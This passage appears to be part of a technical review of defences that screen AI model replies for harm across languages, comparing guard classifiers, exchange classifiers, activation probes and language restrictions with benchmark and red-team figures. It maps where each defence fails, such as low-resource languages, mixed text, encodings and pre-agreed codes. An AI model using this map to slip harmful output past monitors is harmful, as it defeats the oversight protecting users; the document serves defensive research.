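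They trained the multilingual version on about a million replies in 17 languages and tested it on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark with 1,709 conversations in each language. About one reply in six is harmful. The guard's average F1 was 83.1, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and precision is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. The average hides large differences between languages.

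| Language or group | Harmful replies missed (%) | Harmless replies flagged (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6 | 4.7 | 87.1 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8 | 5.2 | 85.5 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 7.5 | 6.0 | 83.1 |
| Arabic | 7.4 | 6.2 | 82.7 |
| Thai | 12.0 | 10.0 | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 22.2 | 12.8 | 64.2 |

Both error rates are worst for Hindi speakers. These rates imply that only about 55 per cent of the Hindi replies the guard flags are harmful, compared with 80 per cent in English. In ordinary traffic, where far fewer than one reply in six is harmful, both percentages would be lower.

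The benchmark also omits the languages that matter most for this kind of evasion, including Igbo, Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu, Amharic, Bengali, Telugu, Lao and Urdu. Nawal and colleagues class Hindi, which has the worst results, as a higher-resource language, so there is little reason to expect good results in Igbo.

Even the score of 83.1 probably overstates the guard's performance somewhat. An earlier version scored 64.9. Lenin and colleagues then looked at which replies in the benchmark it had misjudged, generated new training examples of the same kinds, and retrained it. Misses fell from 1,531 to 360. The new examples did not copy the benchmark's conversations, but they targeted weaknesses that this benchmark happened to expose, and a new test would expose others.

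Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard leads the best competitor scored on the same labels by 5.0 points. Their comparison leaves out a guard from the Chinese company Ant Group. Bai, He and colleagues (2026) present that guard in *SingGuard* and test it and several others on the same benchmark. In the table, the HaloGuard figures come from Lenin and colleagues and the rest come from *SingGuard*.

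| Guard | Harmful replies missed (%) | Flags that were wrong (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-8B | 12.5 | 20.8 | 83.2 |
| HaloGuard 2.0, multilingual | 7.5 | 24.5 | 83.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 8.8 | 26.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 15.1 | 23.6 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 28.7 | 11.7 | 78.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.5 | 3.8 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.1 (a general-purpose model) | 21.2 | 38.3 | 69.2 |
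| ShieldGemma-9B | 68.0 | 4.8 | 47.9 |

The difference of 0.1 at the top is not meaningful, because the two papers' scores for other guards differ by more than that. Llama Guard 3, for example, scores 65.7 in one and 72.0 in the other. The two Qwen3Guard rows are more informative because they compare two settings of the same model. The model labels replies safe, unsafe or "controversial", and the strict setting counts controversial replies as unsafe. Switching from loose to strict roughly halves the misses and doubles the share of flags that are wrong.

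Training guards on more Hindi data may fix much of their trouble with the language. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard built for ten Indian languages, which averages an F1 on replies of 88.4 in those languages and 89.4 in English. The tests differ, so these scores are not comparable with HaloGuard's, but the one-point gap is far smaller than HaloGuard's 23-point gap between English and Hindi. Someone has to collect or translate the training data first, and translation can soften harmful training examples too. Bai and colleagues re-checked every translated example and discarded those whose harmful intent no longer matched the original category.

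Translated test data has the same weakness, and PolyGuardPrompts consists partly of translations. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark without translated data. They extracted safety rules from regulations in the original languages and had models write requests and replies directly in those languages. For 1,000 of the unsafe replies, they also made a safe version with the same length, tone and level of detail, so that a guard could not tell them apart by style. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels 81.6 per cent of the time, which suggests that many of the cases are debatable. The benchmark has 13 language settings, including Turkish, Arabic and two kinds of French, but it also lacks low-resource languages.

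Each example in HaloGuard 2.0's training data uses only one language, so Lenin and colleagues say it only partly covers text that mixes languages. Its rules also treat a rude reply as safe unless it helps someone do harm, so an operator who wants to block insults would need another classifier.

### Reading the reply with its request

An exchange classifier can catch replies whose meaning depends on the request. Cunningham and colleagues built one that first judges the request alone, then checks the reply together with the request, in batches of tokens, as the model writes. The system stores its work on the request so that it doesn't have to reprocess the request for every batch.

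They compared this with their previous system, in which one classifier read the request and a smaller one read only the reply. Attackers tried to find a single method that would make the protected model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each scored on a rubric as at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

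| System | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The exchange classifier's rate was less than half the old system's, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. Even if both systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The two-stage version, tested later with different questions and rewards, had almost the same rate, which makes the improvement more believable. Attackers also took longer to find an attack that answered all eight questions, averaging 27 hours for the four against the old system and 100 hours for the only one against the exchange classifier.

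Part of the gain may come from the exchange classifier being a larger model than the one that read replies in the old system. Its size also meant that the new safeguards took about 50 per cent more computation to run. The two-stage version reduced that computation by a factor of 5.4. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to a stronger one, so its false alarms use some computation but do not block anyone. A later version uses the model's own internal activations for the first stage. It needs less than a fortieth of the computation of the original exchange classifier, and flagged only 0.05 per cent of real traffic.

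These figures cover attacks of every kind, so they don't show how well an exchange classifier handles a reply in Igbo. If the request is in English, the classifier can use it to identify what the user wanted, but it still needs a translation or some ability to process Igbo to tell a refusal from an answer. If the request is also in Igbo, the classifier may be unable to interpret either one.

A classifier that is given the request can also learn to ignore the reply. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of English replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, but only one turned harmful partway through. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9 per cent of pairs, both replies in 45.8 per cent and neither in 40.4 per cent. It never flagged the safe reply alone. In effect, it was classifying the request, and when it did flag a harmful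 reply, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harmful part began.

A guard that relies on the request to judge the reply would block a refusal or a history lesson because the question sounded dangerous. Lenin and colleagues reduced this problem by training on many more matched pairs, all in English. Training in a language the guard handles poorly would probably encourage the same shortcut, since the guard could learn more from the request than from the reply. An operator who adds the request to a translate-then-moderate pipeline should therefore test the guard on translated refusals as well as translated harmful answers.

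### Reading the model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads these numbers. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ the function that turns any number into a probability. For example, if *h* is (2, −1), *w* is (1.5, 0.5) and *b* is −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 82 per cent.

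The probe needs no translator because the model has already interpreted the text. It also takes very little compute. *OmniGuard* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) used a slightly more complex classifier, which took 0.04 seconds on a test where the fastest separate guard took 4.85. The classifier was trained on the layer of Llama 3.3 70B in which a sentence and its translation had the most similar activations, compared with unrelated sentences. It identified harmful requests with 86.2 per cent accuracy across 53 languages and 73.1 per cent across 20 standard codes.

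An operator can use this method only with access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models run by someone else. Verma and colleagues add that the classifier may fail if the model can't interpret the text. This gives an attacker little advantage, since such a model would also write poorly in the code.

Researchers disagree about whether the activations carry enough information in low-resource languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports tests of three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9 per cent in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Their activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests, however. The researchers calculated a "harmfulness direction" by subtracting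 the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, then scored each request by how far its activations pointed that way. A direction calculated from high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages.

Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. In an invented example, harmful requests in English score around 6 and harmless ones around 2, so a threshold of 4 separates them. In Swahili the scores are 3 and 0, so a threshold of 4 misses every harmful request, but a threshold of 1.5 separates the two kinds again. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two examples of each kind in the target language were often enough to choose a better threshold.

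Balani and Panda (2026) argue in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that this test was too easy, because the harmless requests had so little in common with the harmful ones that a probe could separate them by superficial features such as wording. Balani and Panda trained probes on English and tested them in nine other languages, first with ordinary harmless requests and then with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. The table gives the AUC for some of the languages on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

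| Language | Qwen, easy test | Qwen, hard test | Aya, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

In Amharic, the probes did little better than guessing on the hard test, and changing the threshold can't fix that. If harmless requests that sound dangerous also score around 3 in the Swahili example, any threshold that catches the harmful requests will block the harmless ones too.

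Machine translation may explain some of the drop in AUC, because Balani and Panda translated every request with a small No Language Left Behind model. Measured translation quality was almost the same for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. But the quality measure counts overlapping sequences of characters, so a translation can score well while losing the one word that distinguishes killing a process from killing a person, and the hard test depends on such words. With nine languages, Balani and Panda could not establish the cause. The link between the drop and how much text a language has was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for how many tokens its words need.

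In both studies, the probes read activations at the end of the request. When someone asks in English for a reply in Swahili, the probe is reading English, where it performs best, so its weakness in Swahili matters less. That weakness matters more when the request is also in Swahili, or when a jailbreak makes an English request look innocent and the harm is visible only in the reply.

Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on replies, averaging the score over a run of consecutive tokens so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the probes performed about as well as small separate classifiers with almost no extra computation, and combining the two worked better than either alone. If the same holds for Amharic replies, probes would add very little computation to back-translation, but the results on Amharic requests are a reason to test this before relying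 on it.

### Limiting the languages in which a model answers

An operator could also restrict the model to languages that its moderation check handles well. Someone who asks in English for a reply in Igbo would get an English reply or none, and a Swahili speaker might get an answer in English. The English classifier could then check everything the model writes.

Restricting replies to languages the classifier supports closes one route but doesn't fix the model's own weaknesses. In *IndicSafeEval*, requests in Punjabi succeeded more often when the model had to answer in English, so the classifier might have to catch more harmful replies than before, though in a language it supports. The rule also requires a reliable way to identify the language of a reply. Mixed text, unusual spelling and private codes can all confuse a language detector, and an attacker who can no longer use Igbo may try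 one of them.

Almost everyone affected by a ban on a language is an ordinary user who isn't attacking anything. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies in Swahili, 20 of them harmful, and the existing check catches 16. Banning Swahili stops the other 4 but also removes 9,980 harmless replies, about 2,500 for each additional harmful reply stopped. Some of those users could manage with an English answer. Others would use a public translator, which would reintroduce translation errors and leave the users to deal with them.

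Restricting replies in languages that translate poorly is easier to justify on security grounds if the restriction covers only a few subjects, such as making toxic chemicals, because far fewer people would lose something they need. The check would have to recognise the subject, but this is often possible even when the translation drops a crucial step or softens an instruction. If the request is in English, the check can also identify the subject from the request.

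Even if every language stays open, some speakers may still get poor service. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested moderation systems in eleven languages on text written or checked by native speakers. Some of the text was harmless but resembled hate speech, such as a post that quotes a hateful claim to reject it, and the rest was hateful but contained no slurs or swearing. The table shows two of these systems.

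| Language | PolyGuard: harmless text flagged (%) | PolyGuard: hateful text missed (%) | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless text flagged (%) | Qwen3Guard-8B: hateful text missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 8.6 |
| Arabic | 69.0 | 15.9 | 28.7 | 63.4 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 56.7 | 40.0 | 19.9 | 77.1 |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless text in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hateful text in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Arabic speakers may therefore have harmless posts removed and still see abuse. Neither guard was built to moderate hate speech, and the harmless examples were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see fewer false alarms. None of the eleven languages tested is low-resource, so speakers of languages that are, such as Igbo and Amharic, may fare worse.

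Both guards raised the fewest false alarms in Hindi but also missed the most hate there, so counting only false alarms would make Hindi look like the best-served language. The test used Hindi written in Latin letters, which is common online. An operator who approves a language after testing it in one script may be approving a form that many users don't write.

Limiting languages would not protect every English speaker from wrongful blocking either. The same paper cites research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive.

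An operator who wants to restrict only the worst-served languages must first identify them, and small tests can mislead. If a check has a 10 per cent error rate in each of ten languages, testing it on 100 examples per language will show an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst languages by chance. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, detecting a language that is really 10 points worse takes about 200 examples per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. The operator needs that many harmful examples and the same number of harmless ones. Having native speakers label a few hundred Amharic replies takes work, but it is much less of a burden than withdrawing the service from everyone who speaks Amharic.

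### Which defence suits which reply

The form of the reply determines which of these defences can help.

| Form of the reply | Most useful defence | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource language | A strong translator, with the request included in the check | Softened replies to requests that look innocent or that the translator also softens |
| Several languages mixed | A translator or multilingual guard that reads the whole text at once | Harm in a language that the system reads badly |
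| Standard encoding | Software that decodes the text before the usual check | Encodings that the software does not recognise |
| Code defined in the request | An exchange classifier | Codes defined in an earlier message that the classifier does not receive |
| Code agreed beforehand | Withholding text that makes no sense, and possibly a probe | Harmful messages disguised as ordinary text |

There is little evidence for either approach on replies that mix languages. An operator with many bilingual users would need to collect real examples of these replies and test both approaches on them.

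For codes agreed beforehand, the model's activations are the only place where the meaning might still be detectable, because a model that encodes a harmful message has to represent that message in some form. Verma and colleagues' figure of 73.1 per cent gives this some support, but it comes from standard codes in requests, half of which the classifier had seen in training. The impossibility theorem does not rule out probing activations, since it applies only to checks that read the text of the reply.

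Translation is expensive enough that an operator may want to copy the two-stage design and translate only the replies that a cheap first stage flags. If the first stage flags a tenth of the traffic, the operator can spend ten times as much on each translation for the same total. However, a harmful reply that the first stage misses never reaches the strong translator. If the first stage flags 60 per cent of harmful Amharic replies and the second catches 95 per cent of those, overall recall is only 57 per cent. If Amharic makes up a small share of the traffic, it would be safer to skip the first stage and translate every Amharic reply.
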